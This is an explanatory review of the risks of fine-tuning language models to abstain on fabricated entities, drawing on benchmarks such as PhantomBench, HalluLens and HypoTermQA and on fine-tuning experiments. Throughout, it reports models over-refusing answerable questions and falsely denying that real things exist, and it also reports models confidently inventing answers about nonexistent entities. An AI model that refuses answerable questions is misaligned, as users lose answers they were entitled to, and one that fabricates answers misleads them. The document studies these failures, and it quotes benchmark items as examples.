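# Risks of Training Language Models to Abstain on Fabricated Entities

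## Teaching a model to say "I don't know" with things that do not exist

Abstention training fine-tunes a language model to decline questions it lacks the knowledge to answer and to keep answering the rest. One version uses fabricated entities, which are made-up people, places, events and terms. A training example might pair the question "Where did the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival take place?" with the target response "I don't know of any such festival." The name is one of more than 60,000 that Jung and Gonen (2026) generated for *PhantomBench* by recombining pieces of real names, and a search of 3.4 billion documents found no match for it. They built the collection to test models, but a developer could also train a model on such questions, mixed with ordinary questions and answers, in the hope that it will learn to abstain on whatever it does not know.

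That hope reaches well beyond the examples, which concern only things that do not exist.

### Why models guess

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts the next word across a very large body of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur everywhere, and models pick them up reliably. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can have it only from the training text itself. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this observation into a bound. Take any model and use it as a judge of statements: call a statement valid if the model gives it more than a threshold probability, and invalid otherwise. Test the judge on an even mix of valid statements and random errors, and let *m* be the share it gets wrong. The rate *e* at which the model generates errors then satisfies

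*e* ≥ 2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

where V is the set of valid statements, E the set of plausible errors, and δ the gap between the probability that the model and the training text give to the statements above the threshold. For birthdays the two subtracted terms are small (each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one) and *m* is large, because nothing but memory separates the right date from the others. In a simplified setting the bound becomes easy to read: the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Cleaning the errors out of the text does not remove the bound, and neither does adding plenty of abstentions to it.

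Later stages of training are supposed to correct this. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the pretrained model example questions with target responses and adjust the weights to make those responses more probable. Most of the targets are answers, which teach the model to produce a fact when asked if it already holds that fact, but still push it towards a specific, confident reply if it doesn't. The model therefore partly learns a habit of following questions with answers, and it may keep doing so even when it is allowed to decline. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

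Scoring makes matters worse when it rewards guessing over abstaining. If a right answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, so guessing beats abstaining however small *p* is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the 2025 work, gives an example from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The model o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if each error subtracts a point, it scores −51 against −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

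### The case for fabricated entities

An obvious remedy is to include "I don't know" among the fine-tuning targets, but it is hard to decide which questions should get that answer. *R-Tuning* (2023) tests the model on real questions and attaches an expression of ignorance to those it answers wrongly or inconsistently. *KARL* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement-learning alternative, points out that models differ in which questions they can answer reliably, so the labels do not transfer and each new model needs extensive probing.

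Fabricated entities make the probing unnecessary. No model has learned where a nonexistent festival took place, so the abstention label is right for every model. Grading is also simple. *HalluLens* (2025), an earlier benchmark with a task built on invented names, counts any information a model gives about such a name as hallucination, and Jung and Gonen do the same. There is no practical limit on the supply of fabricated entities, since Jung and Gonen's procedure runs on any list of real names.

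The labels are also nearly always correct. An audit in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) found no match or possible match with a real entity for 2,995 of 3,000 prompts about invented subjects. Jung and Gonen found a higher error rate in their data, where a web search flagged 4.6% of the names they rechecked as real. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also acknowledges that nobody can guarantee that a string is absent from training text that outsiders cannot inspect. This is probably a minor problem, because a model is unlikely to know much about a real entity obscure enough to share a randomly assembled name.

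A response can be correctly labeled as an abstention and still contain false claims. Jung and Gonen manually reviewed 64 abstentions and found false claims about something related in 17.2% of them. For example, a model might decline to confirm a made-up accident and then describe another that never happened. A short training target such as "I don't know of any such festival" at least doesn't give the model an example of this.

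### Four cases, and a label for one

Questions about entities fall into four cases, and the right response differs in each.

| Case | Example | Right response | Does fabricated data label it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous entity, known fact | Which country did Santa Anna lead as president? | Answer: Mexico | No |
| Famous entity, unknown fact | In which years was Santa Anna vice president? | Recognise the man, decline to give the years | No |
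| Rare entity | What are the dimensions of Abir Karmakar's artwork "Surface 6"? | Answer if the model has the fact; otherwise abstain, without denying that the work exists | No |
| Fabricated entity | How high is Mount Everbriar? | Abstain | Yes |

The vice-presidency question comes from SimpleQA. The artwork and the mountain come from *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark whose side experiment compared obscure real things with invented ones. Whether Santa Anna's years in office count as an unknown fact depends on the model, and so does the right response about the artwork, so no fixed label for either question suits every model. Fabricated data is convenient because it leaves such questions out.

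The wording of the target response also matters because the model may repeat it about a real festival it has never encountered. In that case, "I don't know of any such festival" is still true, but "There is no such festival" is false.

The fabricated examples are compatible with many rules, so behaviour in the three unlabelled cases depends on how the model generalises. The model could learn to abstain when it lacks the information to answer, which is what the developer wants. It could also learn to abstain whenever a name is unfamiliar, even if it has the answer, whenever a name looks machine-made, or whenever somebody asks where a festival took place. Adding questions about famous entities, with answers the model already has, supplies labels for known facts and rules out blanket refusal. The training data still has no labels for unknown facts about famous entities or for questions about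 rare entities.

Models may respond differently to rare and fabricated entities. Fan and colleagues used the same question templates to ask models about niche and invented artworks and research papers. Without any special abstention training from the experimenters, the models abstained more often on the invented items and tended to hallucinate on the niche ones. The researchers hypothesize that a rare thing leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to make a guess worth trying, while an invented one leaves none. If so, a model could do very well on fabricated names and still make up answers about rare real ones. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns of the opposite problem: a system that abstains based on how familiar a name is will abstain more on rarely mentioned entities, so users asking about them get worse coverage.

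A model trained to abstain on one kind of question can learn to abstain on others. *R-Tuning* tested three models on questions about non-existent concepts. After refusal training on real questions, the models refused between 95.7% and 99.2% of these questions, compared with 1% to 21% after ordinary fine-tuning. Training on fabricated data requires transfer in the opposite direction, from invented things to real ones, and the model must learn to refuse real questions it can't answer while still answering those it can. How well abstention generalises also depends on the training examples. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a Llama model trained to refuse on hallucinations that drew on little stored knowledge of the subject refused 82% of new cases of that kind, while training on hallucinations that grew out of real associations with the subject generalised poorly.

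### Counting the errors

Outcomes fall into four groups, depending on whether the model could have answered the question correctly and whether it answered or abstained.

| | Answered | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Could answer | A: answer given | B: over-refusal |
| Could not answer | C: missed abstention | D: correct abstention |

The measures follow directly:

- over-refusal rate = B / (A + B)
- missed-abstention rate = C / (C + D)
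- precision of abstention = D / (B + D), the share of abstentions that the model was right to make
- recall of abstention = D / (C + D), the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained

Each question has to be classified by whether the model knows the answer. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) count a question as known if the model answered it correctly before fine-tuning. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses a second pass that forces the model to answer the questions it refused in the first. Both methods can count a lucky guess as knowledge.

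Suppose a model abstains on 90% of the questions it could not answer and on 15% of those it could. On a test with 500 of each, it makes 450 correct abstentions and 75 over-refusals, for a precision of 86%. If users then send it 1,000 questions, of which it could answer 900, the same model makes 90 correct abstentions and 135 over-refusals, and its precision drops to 40%. Balanced tests are common. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), for instance, evened out the answerable and unanswerable questions in UnknownBench, a benchmark that includes invented concepts. Of the models compared there, the one that refused most often on factual questions also had substantially higher recall on UnknownBench, but high recall alone could reflect either good judgement or a general readiness to refuse.

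A test made up only of fabricated entities is even worse because it has no top row. B is therefore always zero, so precision is 100% for any model that ever abstains, and a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Jung and Gonen guarded against this by adding common real concepts. The three models that abstained most on fabricated names, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on the real ones, so some of their abstention on fabricated names probably came from a general tendency to abstain.

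Definitions of recall vary between papers. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention research, adds to the denominator wrong answers to questions that human labellers considered answerable, which lowers recall. An and Xu leave those answers out of recall but report them in a separate column. That column is useful because cell A above combines questions the model still gets right with those it used to get right and now gets wrong, and the wrong ones are a sign of lost knowledge.

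### Four risks

Training a model to abstain on fabricated entities carries four main risks. The first is over-refusal and false denial, where the model may abstain on questions about real things it could have answered, or tell users that those things do not exist. Second, it may learn surface cues, such as how invented names look or how the questions are phrased, and keep guessing about real subjects it knows nothing about. Third, it may become miscalibrated, so that how often it abstains does not match how often its answers would have been wrong. Fourth, the fine-tuning may damage stored knowledge, so that the model answers as readily as before but gets more wrong.

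Most of the evidence on these risks is indirect. Benchmarks such as *PhantomBench* and *HalluHard* test finished models, so they measure how models treat invented names but not how training on such names would affect them. Other experiments train models to abstain, but on real questions. An and Xu applied the R-Tuning method to Llama3-8B-Instruct using one set of questions about relations between real things. Accuracy on that set fell from 48.8% to 40.5%. It fell further on questions not used in the training, from 68.4% to 26.3% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge set, and from 65.3% to 14.6% on science exam questions. These drops are alarming for anyone who expects the training to generalise well, though accuracy alone cannot separate refusals from forgotten facts, and a different mix of training questions might do less harm.

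A third group of experiments teaches fabricated facts as if they were true. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses synthetic entities to study the hallucinations that follow when a model learns unknown facts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measured how training on confident documents about non-existent things affects a model's ability to tell real entities from fictional ones. The measure was the average probability the model gave to real entities being real, minus the same average for fictional ones. For one set of invented entities, this difference fell from 0.938 to 0.620 after training. Confidence in the real entities stayed between 0.946 and 0.963, so the model had become more willing to accept invented entities but no more likely to doubt real ones. Abstention training pushes models towards doubt instead, so this result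 is only weak evidence that it won't lead them to deny that real things exist.

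## How fabricated names are made and how closely they resemble rare real ones

Training a model to abstain on fabricated entities can carry over to rare real ones only if the model treats the two alike, which depends partly on where the fabricated names come from. Four benchmarks use different methods to create such names. None of them trains a model, but anyone building a training set would have to choose a method much like one of theirs.

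### Splicing terms and recombining names

Jung and Gonen's PhantomBench contains 62,411 invented terms and entities. Terms are concepts from specialist fields, modelled on real ones such as "nuclear chemistry". Entities, in Jung and Gonen's narrower sense, are named events, works and places, modelled on real ones such as the conference "Computational Methods in Systems Biology".

To make a term, they first collect the words from lists of real medical, scientific and legal terms. They then splice pairs of these words, cutting each at its longest recognisable prefix or suffix and joining the front of one to the back of the other, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule". They add the spliced words to the original ones, then take a real term and swap half its words for others from this pool, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". Because the pool still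 includes ordinary words, some of the results contain no invented word. "Levamisole dermatitis", for example, combines a real drug with a real skin complaint.

Many entity names combine a reusable frame with more distinctive words, and one study uses this pattern to fabricate new names. It counts two- and three-word sequences in each category of names, keeps the frequent ones ("Methods in", "Battle for") as frames, and fills them with rarer words from the same category. This produces "Methods in Intelligent Human" and "Battle for Wagner", but also the clumsier "Hama Battle of Fort". The study left out people to avoid privacy problems, so its results don't show how models treat made-up people.

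Recombination often produces something real. Jung and Gonen therefore searched for every candidate in Dolma, an open training corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), under four patterns of capitalisation, and removed any name with an exact match. This eliminated 31,001 of 109,573 candidates, or 28.3%. Some of those were everyday phrases, and 5,549 appeared more than a thousand times. Another 3,402 appeared exactly once, and a search of a much smaller corpus would have missed many of them.

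Models were then asked about four properties of each surviving name: whether it exists, what it means, when it began or happened, and where. A question such as "Where did 'X' take place?" presupposes that X exists, unlike "Does the term 'X' actually exist?" Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each reply as an abstention or a hallucination. Across six open models, the average hallucination rate was 16.2% on existence questions and 33.4% on meaning questions. When asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" took place, Gemma 3 12B answered North Tarrytown, New York.

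The newest models Jung and Gonen tested were Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash. The table gives their hallucination rates on a subset of about 2,260 names, alongside those of Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller open model.

| Model | Type of name | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Terms | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Entities | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |
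| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Terms | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Entities | 8.7% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Terms | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Entities | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than its predecessor in seven of the eight comparisons, and the old Llama model beat both everywhere except on whether a term exists. Newer models therefore still have the problem, at least when they answer from memory. Jung and Gonen noticed that chat products that search the web first often abstain, probably because the search finds nothing. Extra training on specialist text, none of it aimed at abstention, had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, hallucinated on 47.2% of questions about invented medical terms, against 90.1% for the general Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral did worse than the general model it came from, at 76.0%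 against 66.8%, and so did the legal model SaulLM, at 89.7% against 63.8%.

### Other recipes

UnknownBench, from *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), takes its invented names from an online fantasy-name generator. The researchers put these names into handwritten question templates for animals, foods, countries, medicines, sports and general nouns, and used real names in the same templates as a control. One template produces both "What is the capital city of Eprurg?" and the same question about France. They also replaced a noun in real search queries, which turned a question about the orange stuff on someone's sushi into one about "my Wazzasoft". Other questions in the benchmark have false premises about real things, such as why human blood is colourless. GPT-4, the best model they tested, refused 65.1% of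 all the unanswerable questions and 12.1% of the answerable ones.

A language model can also invent the names. In *HypoTermQA*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2024) had GPT-3.5 propose 50 hypothetical terms made of common words for each of 20 topics. They searched the web for the exact phrases and dropped the 210 of 1,000 that turned up. They then paired each remaining term with real ones that had Wikipedia articles and wrote questions about both. For example, they paired the invented basketball move "Turbo-jump dribble" with the real alley-oop. Such questions are harder to dismiss because part of each is about a real term.

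*HalluLens* uses both approaches. One task mixes words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, then checks the result against the database that supplied those names. This produces names such as "Penapis lusitanica" for an animal. In the other task, language models generate names of businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and a web search is used to remove the real ones. Because models can often detect names they made up themselves, two models propose names and a third combines them.

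All 13 models in HalluLens gave information about mixed names more often than about brainstormed ones. GPT-4o did so for 65.9% of the mixed names and 18.7% of the brainstormed ones. The mixed names were for species and medicines, while the brainstormed ones were for shops, events and gadgets, so how the names were made may not fully explain the gap. Still, a gap this wide gives developers reason to be cautious about assuming that a model trained on one kind of fabricated name will abstain on the other, let alone on rare real things.

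### Evidence of resemblance

Jung and Gonen compared their fabricated names with real ones by human judgement, by how often models abstain, and by how they abstain.

Two fluent English speakers rated 50 invented terms mixed with 10 rare real ones, and 60 invented entities mixed with 12 rare real ones. They scored each name from 1 to 5 for plausibility (whether it looked well formed) and specificity (whether it sounded like a proper name rather than a general description).

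| | Invented | Rare real | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms, plausibility | 3.89 | 3.50 | 0.13 |
| Terms, specificity | 3.06 | 3.25 | 0.77 |
| Entities, plausibility | 3.71 | 4.29 | 0.08 |
| Entities, specificity | 2.64 | 3.62 | 0.02 |

Only the last difference, that invented entities sound vaguer than real ones, is statistically significant. A model might therefore learn to abstain on vague names, and vagueness is one of many features of a name that could reveal its label. The other three results are weak evidence that the names are alike, because a comparison with 10 or 12 real names would detect only large differences. The raters also barely agreed on which terms were plausible (a kappa of 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

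To compare how models behave, Jung and Gonen classed a concept as rare if it had at most 15 matches in the Dolma corpus and common if it had at least 500. They asked eight models the four types of question about terms and about entities, which makes 64 settings, and calculated abstention rates for fabricated, rare and common concepts in each. Across the settings, the rate for fabricated concepts had a correlation of 0.777 with the rate for rare concepts and 0.306 with the rate for common ones. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in one rate that a linear fit to the other explains, about 60% for rare concepts and 9% for common ones.

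Next they sorted the abstentions into five types. A model can express uncertainty, suggest that the user means something else, ask for context, guess at a meaning from the parts of the name, or decline to give the detail while assuming that the thing exists. The distance between two sets of abstentions is

TVD = ½ Σ |p<sub>k</sub> − q<sub>k</sub>|

where p<sub>k</sub> and q<sub>k</sub> are the shares of type *k* in each set. It runs from 0 for identical mixtures to 1 for mixtures with nothing in common, and a distance of 0.09 means that shifting 9% of the abstentions to other types would make the mixtures match. That was the median across models for fabricated and rare concepts. For fabricated and common concepts the median was 0.43, and for rare and common ones 0.42. Fabricated and rare concepts were the closest pair in every model, though the distance between them ranged from 0.04 for Qwen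 2.5 7B to 0.19 for Gemma 3 12B.

One of the eight models, OLMo-7B, was pretrained on Dolma itself, so a count of zero means that the exact name was missing from its pretraining text. For the other models, a count of zero only makes this likely. OLMo's distances were 0.05 between fabricated and rare concepts and 0.30 between fabricated and common ones, so the pattern holds for the model whose counts are most trustworthy.

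### Why the correlation does not settle the matter

Jung and Gonen conclude that non-existent concepts can stand in for rare ones in tests of model behaviour. The correlation also makes it more likely that training on fabricated concepts would carry over to rare ones. If a model already responds to both in much the same way, a change to one response will probably affect the other. But there are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the correlation.

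Each of the 64 points is an average over hundreds of names. Models that abstain readily do so on both fabricated and rare names, which raises the correlation even if a model treats individual names quite differently. The correlation also doesn't show whether models abstain equally often on the two kinds of name. It would be perfect if every model abstained on rare names exactly half as often as on fabricated ones. The figure is therefore consistent with the finding by Fan and colleagues that models abstain more on invented artworks and papers than on obscure real ones.

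The contrast with common concepts also comes partly from the questions. A model asked when or where a familiar scientific term originated may reply that the term has no particular date or place. This reply counts as abstention, and Jung and Gonen found this type much more often for common concepts. Since abstention on common concepts often has little to do with ignorance, a low correlation with it is unsurprising.

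A bigger problem is that the judge recorded only whether a model answered a question about a rare concept, not whether the answer was right. When abstention training carries over to rare names, the added abstentions are helpful if the model knows nothing about the concept but harmful if it knows something.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about rare entities, and training then makes it abstain on 40% of them, regardless of whether its answers were correct. If 200 of the answers were correct, the training prevents 320 hallucinations and removes 80 correct answers. If 700 were correct, it prevents 120 hallucinations and removes 280 correct answers. The abstention rate is 40% in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the result is useful or harmful.

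*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) examined how much models know about rare subjects, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if a model usually produced it when given the article's text up to the point where the fact appears. It counted as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it without that text, including reversed questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them when answering without reasoning first. In such frontier models, encoding rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that models could not recall directly.

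When a strong model fails on a rare subject, it therefore often has the fact but can't recall it. This is probably less common with the rare names in PhantomBench, since a subject with its own Wikipedia article tends to have more than 15 mentions in a large corpus. But users ask about many things that are obscure by Wikipedia's standards, and a blanket "I don't know" to those questions could have serious drawbacks.

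Reasoning can also help a model recall facts about rare real names but not fabricated ones, a difference that abstention rates don't show. Reasoning models in PhantomBench mostly made up answers about fabricated names. On questions about where invented terms came from, DeepSeek-R1 32B hallucinated 59.0% of the time and GPT-OSS 20B, at its low reasoning setting, 72.7%. A medium setting reduced GPT-OSS's rate to 43.9%, although it finished only about a quarter of those replies within the length limit. In a training set of fabricated names, longer reasoning never leads to the answer. If a model learned from such examples to give up early, it would lose some of the rare facts that a little more reasoning would have recovered.

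### Models that refuse everything more often

The models that abstained most on PhantomBench also abstained more on common real names. HalluLens allows a similar check because it has a second set of short questions drawn from Wikipedia, which it assumes is in every model's training text. The table shows results for some of the 13 models.

| Model | Gave information about invented names | Refused Wikipedia questions | Wrong when it answered them |
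|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9% | 56.8% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 83.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 29.6% | 15.9% | 78.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.8% | 63.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.4% | 7.8% | 81.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B looks excellent on invented names in both benchmarks, but it refused five out of six questions about real subjects. Not all of those were over-refusals, because the model was wrong about half the time when it did answer. If the questions it refused were no easier than the ones it answered, the correct answers lost to refusal could still amount to a large share of the whole set, at most about 43%.

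The trade-off doesn't hold across all models. Claude 3 Haiku accepted more invented names as real than Qwen 2.5 14B and also refused four times as many Wikipedia questions, so models differ in how well they distinguish real names from invented ones as well as in how readily they refuse. On a sample of 180 questions, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel found that the Orca 2 models were better than most at spotting invented terms but also rejected real ones more often. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning teaches models a pattern of refusal instead of truthfulness. This is plausible, but it comes from comparing finished models whose training differed in many ways.

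### When the label is wrong

A search can miss real names, so some may remain among the fabricated ones. The 4.6% error rate in PhantomBench comes from a recheck of 2,260 surviving names, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, with access to Google Search, flagged 104 as existing. In a separate check, Jung and Gonen had the model propose variants with the same meaning and looked those up in Dolma. They found at least one variant for 156 names (6.9%). This second figure is too high, because 13 of the 42 flagged names they inspected by hand had a variant that meant something else. For example, "vibration coefficients" does not mean the same thing as the invented "vibratory coefficients". The check can also miss real names, because Dolma stops in 2023 and cannot contain terms coined later.

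Removing the flagged names changed each hallucination rate by at most 1.7 percentage points, so the errors hardly matter for a benchmark. They can matter more in training, because the model learns from each example. If 4.6% of the full collection were real, a developer who trained on it would include about 2,900 real things labeled "fabricated". Most of these would do little damage if the target response is "I don't know of that".

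Training on many fabricated names that nearly match real ones could teach a model to abstain whenever a user misspells the name of something it can describe accurately. For example, PhantomBench includes "constantflow element", which differs from "constant flow element" by a single space. A user who types the first most likely means the second, and the best reply points out the slip and answers the question.

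### How "this does not exist" teaches false denial

If the target response is instead "There is no such thing", every mislabelled example teaches the model to state a falsehood. The larger problem remains even if all the labels are right. Fine-tuning makes the target response more probable for questions like those in the training set. When the model is asked about the "Battle for Wagner", it can't look up whether the battle took place, so it can rely only on its lack of information about it. The rule "if I have no information about a thing, it doesn't exist" fits every fabricated example, but it would also lead the model to deny the existence of real things that its training text never mentioned.

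HypoTermQA is unusual because, for real terms, it scores denying that the term exists separately from admitting ignorance. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B falsely denied the existence of real terms with Wikipedia articles 5% to 9% of the time. The experimenters had not trained either model to abstain, so the figure is a baseline and doesn't measure the effect of such training. For invented terms, the benchmark gives "it does not exist" and "I don't know it" the same credit, so a developer tuning a model to raise that score would have no reason to choose the second, safer wording.

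*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* contains a method that could measure the effect directly. Its authors write the beginning of a model's answer to a question about whether an entity *e* is real or fictional, stopping at "It is", and read off the probabilities of the next word:

p(*e*) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

Each fictional entity was matched with a real one of the same type, for 96 entities in all. Repeating the same measurement on rare real entities before and after abstention training would show whether p(*e*) falls. Comparing training on "I don't know" targets with training on denials would show how much of any fall comes from the wording.

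A correct denial that something exists can become false if someone later gives its name to a real thing. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel illustrate their method with a question about Platypus, a real language model, and "Wolf", which did not exist when they wrote. Anyone could release a model called Wolf, just as anyone could open a bookstore in Hong Kong called Storyhouse. Liu and colleagues defend the use of invented words on the grounds that they simulate concepts that do not exist yet, which a model will encounter after its training ends.

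A fabricated name can also acquire a written record without becoming real. Publishing a benchmark puts its fabricated names online, where they may end up in later training data. To avoid this, Jung and Gonen's procedure and HalluLens both generate new names on demand. *AI naletela na vymyslenú chorobu a rozdávala zdravotné rady* (2026), a report by the Slovak television channel ta3, describes how Swedish scientists planted an online trail for an invented disease, including symptoms, scientific texts and a history. Leading chatbots treated the disease as real and gave out health advice. A worried user who has read about it needs to hear that it was a hoax, and neither "I don't know" nor a bare denial explains that.

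## What happens when a model is trained on facts it does not know

A developer could train a model on the true answers to questions it cannot answer, instead of training it to say "I don't know." But several researchers, including the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, suspected that this does harm, because a model trained to state facts it does not know may learn to make unfounded claims. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this suspicion in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, with a controlled experiment that later studies have repeated and extended. They also tested training the model to say "I don't know."

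### Four grades of knowledge

The model was PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pretrained. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from the public database Wikidata. Each question asks for one fact about one subject, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

A model may answer a question correctly under one prompt and wrongly under another, so Gekhman and colleagues graded each fact using many answers. They asked the model every question with ten different prompts, each containing four example questions of the same kind with their answers. For each prompt they collected one greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. That gave 170 answers per question and more than 15 million for the whole dataset. The grade depends on the shares of greedy and random answers that were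 correct.

| Grade | Greedy answers | Random answers | Example | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always correct | Any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes correct | Any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never correct | Sometimes correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
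| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The grades are somewhat noisy. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) graded the same facts twice for the open model Qwen2-7B without training it in between. About 9% of the highly known facts dropped to maybe known on the second test, and about 5% of the weakly known and unknown facts rose to maybe known. No fact moved between highly known and the bottom two grades, so the distinction between those groups is more reliable than the distinction between either group and maybe known.

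### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of 6,142 questions each and varied the share of unknown facts from none to all. They trained for up to 50 epochs (passes through the training set), by which point the model reproduced every training answer. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the model had to answer them from what it already knew. Lower test accuracy therefore meant errors on facts the model could produce before, which the researchers count as hallucination. They do not distinguish facts the model has lost from facts it still stores but no longer produces.

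The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known facts but only a few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then declined as the model learned the rest. When half the training facts were unknown, test accuracy was 43.0% at the best stopping point and 38.8% after 50 epochs.

A training set with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, which alone could explain the lower accuracy. To test this, the researchers removed the unknown examples and trained on the rest. Removing them made almost no difference to accuracy when training stopped at the best point. After 50 epochs, however, models trained on the full sets were less accurate than those trained only on the known examples, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts. Unknown examples therefore do little harm until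 the model learns them.

A linear equation summarises the relationship:

accuracy = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>kn</sub> · N<sub>kn</sub>/|D| + β<sub>unk</sub> · N<sub>unk</sub>/|D|

Here N<sub>kn</sub> and N<sub>unk</sub> are the numbers of known and unknown training examples that the model has learned so far, and |D| is the size of the training set. The fitted values are β<sub>0</sub> = 36.9, β<sub>kn</sub> = 7.3 and β<sub>unk</sub> = −8.3, and the equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. For the even mix, the equation predicts that learning all the unknown examples lowers accuracy by half of 8.3, or about 4.2 percentage points, which matches the observed drop from 43.0% to 38.8%. The equation alone does not show that the unknown facts caused the drop, since the number learned rises with training time and long training might lower accuracy whatever the data. In the deletion experiment,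 however, models trained only on known facts lost very little accuracy between the best stopping point and the fiftieth epoch, so long training alone does not explain the drop.

The damage also extended to kinds of question absent from training. Gekhman and colleagues trained on 12 relations, such as where a place is or whom a person married, and held out seven others, such as who founded or owns something. On those seven, the coefficients were 3.2 for known facts and −3.0 for unknown ones, and accuracy fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the trained relations. The researchers took this as a sign that the model learns a general habit of giving answers its knowledge doesn't support. Later work favours interference between similar facts as the explanation.

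Training sets drawn from a single grade show how much a model can lose:

| Grade of training facts | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly known test questions, best stopping point | Highly known test questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
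| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts alone, the model failed on 44% of the questions it had answered correctly under every prompt before training. Maybe-known facts made the best training data, apparently because they gave the model practice in retrieving facts it recalled less reliably.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, but the result holds for others. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* repeated the experiment on two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3.1 8B, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers left out the unknown facts.

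### Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know"

In the variant closest to abstention training, Gekhman and colleagues changed the target for every unknown example in the half-known, half-unknown training mix to "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. When trained on the true answers instead, it answered every question and got 43.0% right.

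The rise from 43.0% to 61.8% makes the change look like a pure gain, but the two figures have different denominators. Multiplying the published percentages gives counts that the researchers do not report:

| Target for unknown examples | Training | Correct per 100 questions | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Best stopping point | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Best stopping point | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
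| True answer | 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At the best stopping point, the "I don't know" targets removed 34.6 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 6.7 correct ones. This is a net benefit if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

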